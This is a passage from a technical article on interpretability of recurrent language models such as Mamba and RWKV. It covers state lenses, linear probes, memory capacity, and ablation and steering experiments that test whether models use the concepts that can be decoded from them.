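But the count of five out of six exaggerates the benefit, because multihop is the only task where the residual stream clearly supplies something that the state lens lacks. The gain over the state lens is 0.122 on multihop, 0.032 on multilingual, and between 0.008 and 0.013 on the other three, while the loss on association is 0.006.

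Comparisons with the residual lens need caution, because adding a *scrambled* state to the residual readout raised its score on four of the six families (last column of the table). On order of operations, for example, the score rose from 0.460 to 0.515. It fell on multihop and multilingual. Any added vector can disturb a fixed bias in the ranking and let other words move up, and the test rewards this because it takes the best rank over 63 blocks. The genuine state adds far more to the score than the scrambled one on every family except poetry.

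### Mamba-1 and Mamba-3

The result is not peculiar to Mamba-2. Wang and Reid also tested Mamba-1 2.8B and two versions of Mamba-3, called SISO and MIMO (single-input and multi-input), which differ in whether a head processes one input or several at each step. In all of these models, the joint readout beats the residual Jacobian lens on at least five families. Here are its scores on three of the four:

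| Family | Mamba-1 2.8B | Mamba-2 2.7B | Mamba-3 SISO 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.554 | 0.679 | 0.484 |
| Multilingual | 0.710 | 0.647 | 0.393 |
| Order of operations | 0.801 | 0.807 | 0.518 |
| Poetry | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.050 |
| Association | 0.337 | 0.231 | 0.141 |
| Typo | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.560 |

Mamba-3 scores lowest throughout, but it is about half the size of the other models and has only 23 blocks to read, compared with 63. Mamba-1 does about as well as Mamba-2 although its state has only an eighth as many values, so a larger state evidently doesn't guarantee that more of its contents can be decoded into words.

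### Where the words are found

In all three generations of Mamba, recovery on the multihop, multilingual and order of operations tasks peaks at an earlier block in the state than in the residual stream. We would expect this if a block stores the hidden step at an earlier token and the model retrieves it into the stream later. At the final position, that block's state would then hold the step from the start, but the step would reach the stream only after the block reads it out. The typo task often shows the reverse order, perhaps because recognising a misspelled word is an early step in processing the word itself.

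The state lens's advantage doesn't depend on the choice of depth. Between blocks 16 and 48 of Mamba-2, it scores 0.444 on multihop, against 0.313 for the residual Jacobian lens, and 0.589 on order of operations, against 0.266. In the middle half of the other Mamba models, the state lens scores higher on five families and lower on typo.

Within a block, the directions most useful for reading out concepts differ from those that matter most for the model's output. For each Mamba-2 block, Wang and Reid found 16 output directions that the residual and state lenses share. In the middle half of the network, these directions account for 66% of the state lens's squared size on average, compared with under 1% for random directions. Restricting the joint readout to the shared directions cut its multihop score from 0.679 to 0.233, while removing them lowered that score only to 0.643 and raised the typo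 score from 0.714 to 0.782.

A formula that Ostrow and colleagues use for the residual lens helps explain this, and it applies equally to the state. Any lens matrix can be split into pairs of an input direction $v_i$ and an output direction $u_i$, with a strength $\sigma_i$. Before normalisation, the score of word $q$, whose unembedding vector is $w_q$, is

$$\text{score}(q) = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (w_q \cdot u_i)(v_i \cdot s)$$

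A direction can have a large $\sigma_i$ because it raises the scores of thousands of words by similar amounts, but this does little to rank one of them above the rest. Weaker directions that each raise the scores of only a few words can then determine which words rank highest.

### Seattle and May

The recovery test reads the state at a single point, but the same lens can track a concept through the text. In the Space Needle prompt, "Seattle" disappears from the residual lens's output partway through the question and reappears at the last token. At block 28 of Mamba-2, the state lens ranks the word first at every position from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt.

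The state thus appears to carry the city across the gap. However, a word can also stay visible because the network keeps recomputing it. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid found that content that seemed to persist between passes in Huginn depended on continual recomputation from the input, which the model's repeated layers receive again at each pass. Storage is the more likely explanation for "Seattle", since no block's residual readout shows the word during the gap, though the residual lens could have missed it.

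The pattern is reversed when Mamba-2 is asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald. It correctly answers 5. The intermediate answer, "May", becomes prominent in the residual stream near the end of the prompt, but it never enters the state lens's top 100 at any block or position. Mamba-2 may work out the month only when it needs to convert it into a number, in which case the month doesn't need to be stored for later tokens. Or the state may hold the month in a form that the averaged lens doesn't pick up.

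Wang and Reid chose these two prompts as illustrations. They don't report how often concepts persist in the state after leaving the residual stream, so the examples show that both patterns occur, but not which is typical.

### Eighty words and a shifting count

The word-list experiment measures persistence without relying on a chosen story. The model reads an instruction to remember a list, then 80 words: 20 countries, 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. At each comma, Wang and Reid count how many of the words read so far appear in the state lens's top five at one or more blocks. They average the count over the last quarter of the list.

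The result is 7.5 words for Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2, and the readout-only lens gives 7.8 for Mamba-1. A lens that ranked 50,000 vocabulary items at random at each of 63 blocks would find about 0.4, so the counts are well above chance. But that baseline is too easy to beat, because a lens that detected only "a list of cities" might rank London and Tokyo near the top whether or not the model had stored them individually. Counting how many equally common cities that were not on the list also rank near the top would show how many of the hits arise this way.

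The count depends heavily on how many blocks the lens reads. Wang and Reid found 0.3 words in Mamba-1 when they read a sparse selection of its blocks, and 7.5 when they read all 63. For Mamba-2, going from 23 blocks to 63 raised the count from 3.1 to 6.7. In the incomplete readings, each generation of Mamba appeared to hold more words than the one before, but this trend disappeared once the coverage was equal.

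The number of words decoded also depends on how the readout is scored. As an alternative to ranking, Wang and Reid rebuilt the lens-transformed state at each block as a sum of up to 25 word vectors with positive weights. This method gave 18.7 words for Mamba-1 and 18.6 for Mamba-2, about two and a half times as many as the top-five count gave for the same models and states.

The same top-five count for the residual stream is 2.1 words in Pythia and 0.7 in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger transformer. A lens on the current residual vector doesn't read a transformer's stored keys and values, so these counts don't show that transformers retain less of the list.

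### What the lens recovers and what the model remembers

The state contains much more information than the words listed by the lens. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a second copy of Mamba to reconstruct a whole text from the final state of a frozen first copy. The second copy received the recurrent state of every block and the few recent inputs that Mamba keeps for its convolution. With the 130-million-parameter model, the reconstructions scored 85.0 out of 100 for overlap with the original words on 128-token passages and 66.6 on 256-token passages.

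A trained decoder can make the state seem to hold more information than it does, because the decoder is a language model and can fill gaps with plausible guesses. On random sequences of 256 numbers, where there is nothing to guess from, its score fell to 0.5. That drop may overstate the loss, though, since Hossain and colleagues trained the decoder on ordinary text and acknowledge that its errors can be mistaken for forgetting. The state lens applies one fixed matrix per block, so it is less flexible and can't fill gaps by composing a likely sentence.

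That rigidity makes a blank readout poor evidence of an empty state. The clearest example is Ouro, a transformer that runs the same 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at Ouro's final output showed little but punctuation during the first three passes. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* aimed a separate lens at the end of each pass and found meaningful content from the second pass onwards. At the end of each pass, Ouro converts its results into a form that the unembedding can read, and the next pass re-encodes them in its own coordinates. In a test with one hidden concept, "Italy", the average derivative failed to carry the concept across this boundary, although it was present on both sides.

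The state lens is fitted on passages that end at 128 tokens, but an 80-word list with commas runs to about 160. Some of the effects it is used to detect therefore take longer to appear than any it averaged over during fitting. Like the residual lens, it can only produce single vocabulary items. In one of Anthropic's tests on a transformer, the hidden concept "photosynthesis" appeared only as the fragment "phot".

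The word-list experiment doesn't test recall, because the text ends with the list and the model never has to repeat any of it. When asked to recall a word, the model could answer with a different one even if the lens can read the right word in the state, or answer correctly even if the lens can't.

A model can also fail to recall something because it stored it poorly, even when its state has enough capacity. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a name, then a phonebook, and asked for that person's number. Accuracy fell as the phonebook grew, even though the name came first and identified the relevant entry. When the models were made to write that entry's ten digits more strongly into the state, accuracy became nearly perfect without any change in the state's size.

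## What can linear probes recover from the state, and what does compression hide?

A linear probe on the recurrent state can test for properties that no single word expresses, which the state lens can't do. But the probe can only compute weighted sums of the state's values, and a recurrent block stores many facts in the same values, so what the probe can recover depends on how the block stores them.

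### Sixteen facts in one matrix

Suppose one head of a recurrent block has stored $n$ pairs, each linking a key vector $k_i$ (for someone's name, say) to a value vector $v_i$ (for that person's profession). Leaving out decay, its state is a sum of products:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^\top$$

To look up the person with key $k_j$, the head multiplies the state by a query equal to that key. If every key has length 1, it gets

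$$S k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

This is the wanted value plus interference from all the others, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the query. Orthogonal keys would remove the interference completely, but keys of 64 numbers, as in RWKV-5, allow at most 64 orthogonal directions. Two random keys of that size typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. With 16 stored pairs, 15 unwanted values leak into the answer. If the values are equally long and unrelated, the length of the interference relative to the wanted value is

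$$\sqrt{15/64} \approx 0.48$$

Decay reduces the interference for recent pairs and increases it for old ones. If the state shrinks by 10% between one pair and the next, then by the time the head has stored the sixteenth pair, the first has shrunk to 21% of its original size, while the fifteen newer pairs have shrunk less.

| Pairs stored | Pair looked up | Interference ÷ wanted value | Cosine of result with wanted value |
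|---|---|---|---|
| 16, no decay | any | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 32, no decay | any | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 16, 10% decay | newest | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 16, 10% decay | oldest | 1.36 | 0.59 |

For the oldest pair, the interference is larger than the value. This is consistent with earlier work, cited by Hossain and colleagues, which found that a token's influence in Mamba falls exponentially with distance. The figures give only a sense of scale. A trained model's keys can overlap less than random ones, and the model can skip unimportant tokens, but a thousand-token text also contains far more than 16 things to store.

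Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, call decay "a blunt tool", because it can't remove only the value stored under one key. RWKV-7 builds on an alternative called the delta rule, which an earlier model, DeltaNet, uses in this form:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1} k_t)\, k_t^\top$$

The bracket is the difference between the new value and what the state already returns for $k_t$. With $\beta_t = 1$ and a key of length 1, adding this difference replaces the old value, so an immediate lookup with $k_t$ returns exactly $v_t$. Later writes with overlapping keys change that result.

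### Known keys and changing questions

A linear probe multiplies every entry of $S$ by a fixed weight and adds up the results. To measure the value stored under a known key $k$ along some direction $u$, the experimenter can set the weights to $W = uk^\top$, which gives exactly $u^\top S k$. A fixed probe can therefore read what the state holds under one known key, with some noise from interference.

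*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studies small Mamba models trained to read a list of key–value pairs and later recall the values. The raw state shows no clear pattern, but projecting it onto the vocabulary gives a score for each combination of a key word and a value word, and these scores approximately recover all the pairs in the context at once.

The difficulty starts when the text decides which key matters. Suppose a state stores the favourite colours of Mia and Leo under orthogonal keys, so there is no interference, and the text then asks about one of them:

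| The state stores | The text asks about | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mia red, Leo blue | Mia | red |
| Mia red, Leo blue | Leo | blue |
| Mia blue, Leo red | Mia | blue |
| Mia blue, Leo red | Leo | red |

A linear probe that receives both the state and the query computes $f(S) + g(q)$, where a positive result means "red". For the first and last rows to be right, both sums must be positive, so the two values of $f$ and the two values of $g$ must add up to more than zero. For the middle rows to be right, the same four numbers must add up to less than zero. So no linear probe can get all four rows right, even though the memory is perfect. The model can, because it multiplies the state by the query instead of adding them.

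An experimenter can get around this by multiplying the state by the model's query before fitting the probe, or by reading the residual stream after the block has done the lookup. Sometimes changing the labels is enough. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes on a transformer trained on the board game Othello read the board accurately when each square was labeled "mine", "yours" or "empty". Whether a disc is black depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, the same kind of combination as in the table.

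A probe can also sometimes succeed without the query. In the phonebook experiments of Yarden and colleagues, the question came first, so the model could in principle store the relevant entry more strongly than the rest. In one test, they replaced the phone numbers with 20 possible professions and trained linear probes on the flattened state, captured after the model had passed the relevant entry. A probe can't look up a name that changes from prompt to prompt, so it can succeed only if the right profession stands out in the state for some other reason. Placing the word "target" before the relevant entry made the profession easier to decode, and decodable at considerably earlier layers.

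Probes on the residual stream suggest why. With the marker, a linear probe could distinguish relevant from irrelevant entries after one or two blocks. Without it, the probe's accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten. Relevance became decodable from the gates, which control how strongly a block writes, several blocks later. So the early blocks wrote the relevant entry into their states before the model had computed that it was relevant. In this experiment, a poor probe score reflected how the model had stored the fact, not only a limitation of the probe.

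### Perfect recall from an unreadable state

Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, studied a model whose recall is nearly perfect but whose state is hard to decode with linear probes. The model has 14 million parameters and two blocks, each with a 64 × 64 state updated by the delta rule. Each test sequence links 32 words in a random cycle, so that every word is the key for the next, and the model must then give the successor of one of them. It picks the right word out of the 32 in 99.95% of cases, compared with 3% for guessing.

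Larson fitted ridge probes, linear regressions that penalize large weights, to predict the vector that represents the right answer. Larson fitted them on 24,576 fresh examples. Their inputs were states already multiplied by a query, which avoids the problem of Mia and Leo. The control column comes from probes fitted to shuffled data.

| What the probe reads | Cosine with the target | Control |
|---|---|---|
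| First block's state × query | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| Second block's state × query | 0.167 | 0.104 |
| Hidden vector just before the output head | 0.894 | 0.094 |

The first row is the most informative. When Larson erased the first block's state before the question, accuracy fell to between 0.02% and 3.4%, depending on the training run. Erasing the second block's state left accuracy above 99%. The model depends on the first state for its answers, yet the probe on that state did hardly better than its control.

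Interference alone can't explain the low measured cosines. Even without the delta rule, storing 32 pairs with random keys would leave a cosine of about 0.82 between the retrieved and the stored value. The width of the readout also limits the cosine. Multiplying the state by the query gives 64 numbers, but the model's hidden vectors have 256. If the target vectors are just as wide and spread over all 256 dimensions, a linear map from 64 numbers could reach a cosine of only about 0.5 even after perfect retrieval, and the measured values are well below that too.

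The later layers must therefore turn a readout that a linear probe can't decode into a vector that it can. One way is to use the fact that the answer must be one of a known set of words. In the example with random keys, the lookup returns the right value with a weight of 1 and each wrong one with a weight of around 0.125. A nonlinear layer can suppress the small contributions and output a clean vector for the largest. A linear probe can't do this because it can't scale contributions differently according to their size. The layers may also translate the value from the coordinates in which the block stored it into those the output head uses.

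Larson's results don't show which of these the model does, or that the state stores its facts nonlinearly. Training rewarded the model for producing a vector close to the target, so a high cosine near the output is partly a result of that objective. The probe results come from a single training run, and Larson chose the ridge penalty's strength on the same examples used for the final scores. That choice could only have raised the scores, so the low scores for the states are more convincing.

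### Counts, grammar and chess

Most studies of other properties have examined layer outputs instead of the recurrent state. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, trained ten architectures, including Mamba, RWKV, an LSTM and transformers, on artificial languages. For each language, a randomly generated automaton with 4 to 12 states determined which symbols could follow one another. The models were given 10 to 20 strings from a new language and had to infer its rules as they processed the strings.

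The probes received a layer's output and a candidate symbol, and predicted how often that symbol had followed the current context. Because the candidate varies, a linear probe would face the same problem as with Mia and Leo. Akyürek and colleagues used small neural networks instead. For single symbols, the probes recovered frequencies with reasonably low error from every architecture. For patterns of two or three symbols, they did substantially better on transformers than on any other model, but transformers had no clear advantage on raw counts. Probes on transformers were also best at detecting whether a pattern had occurred at all, followed by those on Mamba and RetNet, a recurrent model.

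The recurrent models may never have computed these frequencies. They also predicted the next symbol less well than transformers, and most did worse than simple pattern counting unless they had a great deal of training data. Alternatively, the state may have contained the frequencies without the block reading them out, in which case probes on layer outputs would miss them. The results therefore don't establish that recurrent models hide these frequencies from probes.

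*Lost in State Space* trained a probe on the state itself, and the probe failed completely. The paper averaged the 16 values in each channel of Mamba-130M's final state and trained a small neural network on the result to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The network labelled all 1,043 test sentences grammatical, including the 322 that weren't. Its Matthews correlation was 0.000, on a measure where a constant answer scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1. A probe on the average of the model's token outputs scored 0.253.

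The paper attributes this to the geometry of the state. The averaged states of unrelated sentences had a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999, so the probe supposedly received the same input every time. But a probe on the same kind of averaged state classified the sentiment of film reviews with 79.0% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for the token outputs. A constant input would have given about 50%, since about half the reviews are positive. The states must therefore differ in ways that a probe can use, even though they share a very large common component, which the experimenters could have removed by subtracting the average state.

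Averaging the 16 values also discards most of the state's structure. Mamba weights them with $C_t$, but the average weights each by $1/16$, which amounts to one arbitrary query of the many the model could make. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a probe could find in the full state.

The closest work on board games is HaileyStormC's independent project *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, which trained a 50-million-parameter Mamba on the text of chess games. Linear probes fitted on 14,000 games and tested on 5,000 predicted the material balance (which side has more valuable pieces) with high accuracy at most layers and stages of the game. They also predicted a chess engine's evaluation of the position. HaileyStormC says the probes read the model's "internal state", which could mean the residual stream or the recurrent state, and shows the results only as heatmaps.

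The project takes them as evidence that Mamba tracks the pieces on the board. However, it has no probe for individual squares, and a model could estimate material balance more simply. Chess notation marks captures with an "x", so a running count of each side's captures would be informative.

A stricter test is to recover the exact current order of a set of objects. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia transformers to track three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered the correct order for sequences whose length grew exponentially with layer depth. This suggests that each layer combines the layer below's results for neighbouring stretches of the sequence.

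A recurrent model could instead update the order in its state at every token. Peng and colleagues prove that RWKV-7 can do this for five objects with a single layer. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, transformers and recurrent models with diagonal updates, such as Mamba, cannot do it for arbitrarily long sequences with a fixed number of layers. A linear probe on one RWKV-7 state might therefore recover the current order at every position, while the same probe on Mamba should fail on long sequences. No one appears to have published this comparison.

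### What a longer text costs

*A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of probes on Mamba and transformers as the text gets longer. Each prompt contained either a set of documents and a question, or a list of random key–value pairs and a request for one of them. Each linear probe was trained on 20,000 examples to identify which document or pair held the answer from the last token's vector. All the models were trained on the Pile.

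The table shows each model's percentage accuracy at its best layer, averaged over the two tasks. These values were calculated from the reported last-layer accuracy and its difference from the best-layer accuracy.

| Length in tokens | GPT-Neo-2.7B | Pythia-2.8B | Mamba-1 2.8B | Mamba-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| 1,000 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 74.2 | 74.8 |
| 2,000 | 78.4 | 76.3 | 55.7 | 58.8 |
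| 4,000 | – | – | 48.9 | 43.0 |

The four models are practically tied at 300 tokens, but at 2,000 tokens the probes on the two Mamba models are about 20 points behind. Accuracy would fall with length in any case, because a longer prompt has more documents or pairs to choose from, but that affects all the models equally. We would expect the gap to grow if a state of fixed size had to hold more and more pairs.

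Mamba-2 has a larger state than Mamba-1 but hardly does better, and at 4,000 tokens it does worse, so state size can't be the only limit. A probe on the last token also depends on whether the model retrieved the right item, and Mamba-2 may store information it fails to retrieve.

The choice of layer matters almost as much as the architecture. At 2,000 tokens, probes on the last layer scored 14 to 25 points lower than probes on the best layer. The best layer was around the tenth of 32 in the transformers, between the fourth and fourteenth of 64 in Mamba-2 2.7B, and around the 28th of 64 or later in Mamba-1. Probing at the transformers' best relative depth would therefore be too late in Mamba-2 and too early in Mamba-1.

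### Choosing where to read

Token position matters as well as depth. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) traced how Mamba-130M completes a repeated phrase, for example by predicting "Potter" after a second "Harry". They replaced activations with those from an altered text, one component at a time, and measured the effect on the prediction. The state of block 17, out of 24, had the largest effect. The crucial input to that state came one token after the first "Potter", where the short convolution, which mixes the last few tokens, had combined "Harry" and "Potter".

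A probe on this state at the word "Potter" would therefore be one token too early. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in a preliminary look at a second task and don't know why it arises. The delay isn't universal. In the small models of *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, the convolution leaves values in place and shifts keys forward by one token, so a key and the value that follows it can enter the state together at the value's position. The safest approach is to fit probes at both the token of interest and the next one.

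The size of the state's entries also differs greatly between models. Peng and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter versions of RWKV-5, RWKV-6 and RWKV-7 on ten long book passages. In RWKV-7, the entries stayed around 1 in size, while the two older models regularly produced entries in the thousands. Scale matters for a ridge probe because it penalises the square of each weight. An entry a thousand times larger needs a weight a thousand times smaller to have the same effect, so its penalty is a million times smaller. Unless the experimenter first rescales every entry to a similar spread, the probe will rely on the largest entries, whether or not they are the most informative.

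Peng and colleagues also measured the stable rank, a rough count of how many directions in a matrix carry substantial weight:

$$\text{SR}(S) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values, which measure the strengths of its separate directions. Beyond 32 tokens, RWKV-7's states had a lower stable rank than those of the older models, even though RWKV-7 does better on tasks that need long-term memory. A lower stable rank would normally be a sign that the states hold less information, but Peng and colleagues suggest that RWKV-7 compresses information more efficiently.

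But a state with a low stable rank can still have many directions for a probe to read. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and fifteen of 1 has a stable rank of only 1.15, yet a probe could use all 16 directions. Stable rank describes how evenly the state spreads its weight across directions. Only a probe on actual facts could show whether RWKV-7's states are easier or harder to decode, and Peng and colleagues didn't run one.

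Hoang and colleagues also measured how much each token's vector changes from one layer to the next. In the two transformers, vectors from neighbouring layers had cosine similarities of about 0.9 to 1 until a drop near the end. In Mamba-2 2.7B, the similarity stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 until layer 51 and then rose to 0.8. In Mamba-1 2.8B, it started at 0.3, fell to zero or below at two middle layers, and ended at about 0.6. Different tokens in the same text also stayed more distinct in the Mamba models, with typical similarities of 0.1 to 0.3, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 in the transformers.

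These numbers are very surprising if they describe the residual stream. Each block adds an update to the stream. If the update is at right angles to the stream, it must be more than three times as long as the stream to bring the cosine between the block's input and output down to 0.3. Fifty such blocks in a row would make the stream about $10^{26}$ times longer. The only alternative is that nearly every block erases most of what it receives, which would contradict the idea that Mamba's early blocks overwrite the input word slowly.

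Some Mamba software keeps each block's update and the running total in separate variables, and recording the update by mistake would produce low similarities like these. Researchers should check for this mistake before attributing the difference to the architecture. It would also affect the Mamba columns in the table above.

*Towards Universality* found much more similarity between the two architectures. It compared sparse autoencoders trained on the residual streams of Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M. These autoencoders rewrite each activation as a combination of a few learned features. The paper matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature that was active on the same tokens. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.73 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds. A feature in layer $l$ of Pythia's 12 most often had its match around layer $2l$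 of Mamba's 24. So, at least in these small models, relative depth is a reasonable first guess about where to read the residual stream.

### Controls for a state with too many values

With 5,000 labelled examples, a probe on one Mamba-2 block has far more weights than data, so infinitely many settings fit the training labels perfectly. A **ridge penalty** picks out one with small weights. If the rows of $X$ are the states and $y$ contains the labels, the solution is

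$$w = X^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} y$$

The matrix to invert has only 5,000 rows and columns, one for each example, so fitting the probe is practical. The penalty strength $\lambda$ and the layer both have to be chosen on examples that are not used for the final score. Reporting the best test score over all blocks gives a result that is too high, especially for Mamba, which has more blocks.

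**Shuffling the labels** measures the score a probe gets when the states carry no information about their assigned labels. In Larson's experiment this score was about 0.1 rather than 0, probably because the target vectors share a common direction that a probe can predict without information about the question. The second block's score of 0.167 is therefore only 0.063 above its control.

An untrained model is an especially important control for recurrent networks, because they accumulate their inputs even with random weights. If a state keeps 99% of its contents at each step, a word from 50 tokens ago remains at 61% of its original strength. A linear probe could detect "excellent" in such a state and predict that a review is positive, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. It could count the captures in a chess game in the same way. The Othello study included a randomly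 initialised transformer as a baseline, but the chess study reports none, so we can't tell how much of the probes' accuracy comes from what Mamba learned.

Comparing the state probe with a residual-stream probe fitted to the same examples at the same block and position shows whether the state adds anything. The state has 256 times as many values as the residual stream, so the comparison is fair only if both probes have a similar number of inputs. A random projection can reduce the state to 2,560 numbers while preserving the cosine similarity between any two states to within about 0.02, which is usually enough for a ridge probe. If the state still gives better predictions, it holds information in linear form that the residual stream at that position lacks.

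## Does the model use what the lenses and probes can read?

A probe that passes all of these controls shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model relies on it.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), to predict which bracket to close next. On the harder versions of the task, a probe on the residual stream estimated nesting depth with a correlation of 0.67, yet removing the directions the probe used did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a random link. However, further edits to the inputs of the attention mechanism suggested that depth helps to direct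 attention.

Whether a model uses a concept can also depend on the task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in several tasks on a Spanish passage. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the activations changed Claude's answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But after the same replacement, Claude still continued the passage in Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

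A model can also depend on something that probes barely detect, as Larson's small recall model depended on its first block's state. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the same in the middle layers of vision transformers that count objects, where the objects' vectors influenced the count although a linear probe could hardly read it from them. It found the reverse in the last layers, where the probe read the count well from vectors that no longer influenced it.

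A probe's weights don't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truth probe into simpler learned features and removed some of them from the model. Removing features chosen partly for their activity changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as removing the features that best matched the probe's direction. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

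### Removing the words that the lens finds

The state lens and the residual Jacobian lens both supply directions to change. Ignoring normalisation, the state lens gives a word with unembedding vector $w$ the score

$$w \cdot (J^s s) = \big((J^s)^\top w\big) \cdot s$$

so every word has its own direction in the state, $(J^s)^\top w$. Scaled to length 1, this is the vector $a$ below. Removing the word from the state means subtracting the part of the state that lies along $a$:

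$$s' = s - (a \cdot s)\,a$$

The same formula works for the residual stream, with the residual lens supplying the direction.

Wang and Reid ran Mamba-2 once on each prompt. At each block and token, they picked up to ten word directions that together best approximated the activation. They then ran the prompt again, removing all of these directions throughout the middle half of the network. Mamba-2 answered 37 questions correctly in the first run, and the table shows how many of those it still answered correctly in the second.

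| What they removed | Correct answers left, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| Up to ten lens directions from the state | 37 |
| Up to ten lens directions from the residual stream | 22 |
| The same, using the lens with row 2107 set to zero | 12 |
| Other large coordinates of the residual stream (two controls) | 22 and 26 |
| Coordinate 2107 of the residual stream | 0 |

Removing the directions from the state did no damage. Removing them from the residual stream led to 15 fewer correct answers, but so did one of the controls, which removed individual coordinates with a similar amount of variance, chosen without regard to words. The loss therefore doesn't show that the model used those concepts. Damage alone also doesn't show that a coordinate represents a concept. Mamba-2 can't answer anything without coordinate 2107 (last row), which accounts for about 85% of the residual stream's squared length but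 doesn't stand for any known concept.

The table's third row is the best evidence that the lens's directions matter in the residual stream. Row 2107 makes many words' directions similar, so ten of them may amount to little more than one direction. With that row zeroed, the ten directions differ more, and removing them did more damage than either control. However, zeroing row 2107 also lowered some of the lens's recovery scores, so the extra damage doesn't mean that the altered lens is better at finding what the model uses.

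### Why an intact answer doesn't prove disuse

With 37 questions, a perfect score still allows for a true loss of up to about 9% of answers. Redundancy is a larger problem. If a model holds "Seattle" in two places and either is enough to produce "Canada", removing one copy does not change the answer, even if the model normally uses both. Wang and Reid removed words only from the middle 33 of Mamba-2's 64 blocks, so the states of the other blocks kept their contents. When they edited the state, the residual stream could still carry the concept. A stronger test would remove the concept from the state and the residual stream at once.

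A lens direction also only approximates the direction that the model uses. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, points out that removing the lens direction therefore removes only part of the concept, and predicts that such errors will matter more for interventions than for reading. Suppose the lens direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction along which the model reads a concept. Removing the lens direction then reduces what the model reads by $0.5^2$, or a quarter, and the remaining three quarters may be enough for the model to use the concept.

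Redundancy also occurs outside recurrent models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched language models for small sets of connections that could perform a task by themselves, and found many such sets with little overlap. One set had only three connections, and the model could still perform the task with any one of the three removed.

Coarser interventions, such as Larson's erasure of a whole state, show that recurrent models use their state. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied sentences in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. They found evidence that layer 39 is a bottleneck for this task and that its recurrent state stores the names linearly. The null result on Mamba-2 covers only ten word directions in each state, so the model may use the concepts in some other form.

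### Replacing one word with another

Replacement is a more specific test than removal because it predicts a particular new output. Let $a$ be the direction of the word to replace, $b$ the direction of the new word, both of length 1, and $d = b - a$. **Coordinate exchange**, the method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced, swaps the amounts of the two words in the activation and leaves everything else alone:

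$$s' = s - 2\,\frac{d \cdot s}{d \cdot d}\,d$$

**Sign-guarded steering**, which Wang and Reid propose, always pushes towards the new word:

$$s' = s + |a \cdot s|\,d$$

The difference matters when the activation has a negative amount of the old word. The table shows two examples in which $a$ and $b$ are at right angles, and lists the amount of the old word first.

| Before | After exchange | After sign-guarded steering |
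|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |
| (−3, 1) | (1, −3) | (−6, 4) |

In the second row, exchange reduces the amount of the new word from 1 to −3, but the experimenter wants to increase it.

Wang and Reid tested both on questions that ask for any member of a category. Asked to name a country, for example, Mamba-1 answered "Canada" and ranked "Brazil" 20th. They then edited the activations from "Canada" to "Brazil" at every token, in the middle half of the network. A trial succeeded if the new word, which always started outside the top ten, entered the top five. As a control, they moved the activations in random directions by the same amount as the real edit at each block and token.

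| Model and place of edit | Trials | Exchange | Sign-guarded steering | Random directions (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, state | 446 | 31 | 290 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mamba-2, state | 335 | 1 | 258 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mamba-3, state | 728 | 7 | 662 | 3, 5, 10 |
| Mamba-2, residual stream | 335 | 120 | 291 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Pythia, residual stream | 399 | 242 | 298 | 2, 5, 4 |

*The random directions match the size of the sign-guarded edits.*

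Steering Mamba-2's state alone put the new word in the top five in 77% of trials and in first place in 61%. The random controls rule out that any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. Reversing the direction of the edit produced no successes and lowered the new word's rank in all 335 trials, confirming that the effect depends on the edit's direction.

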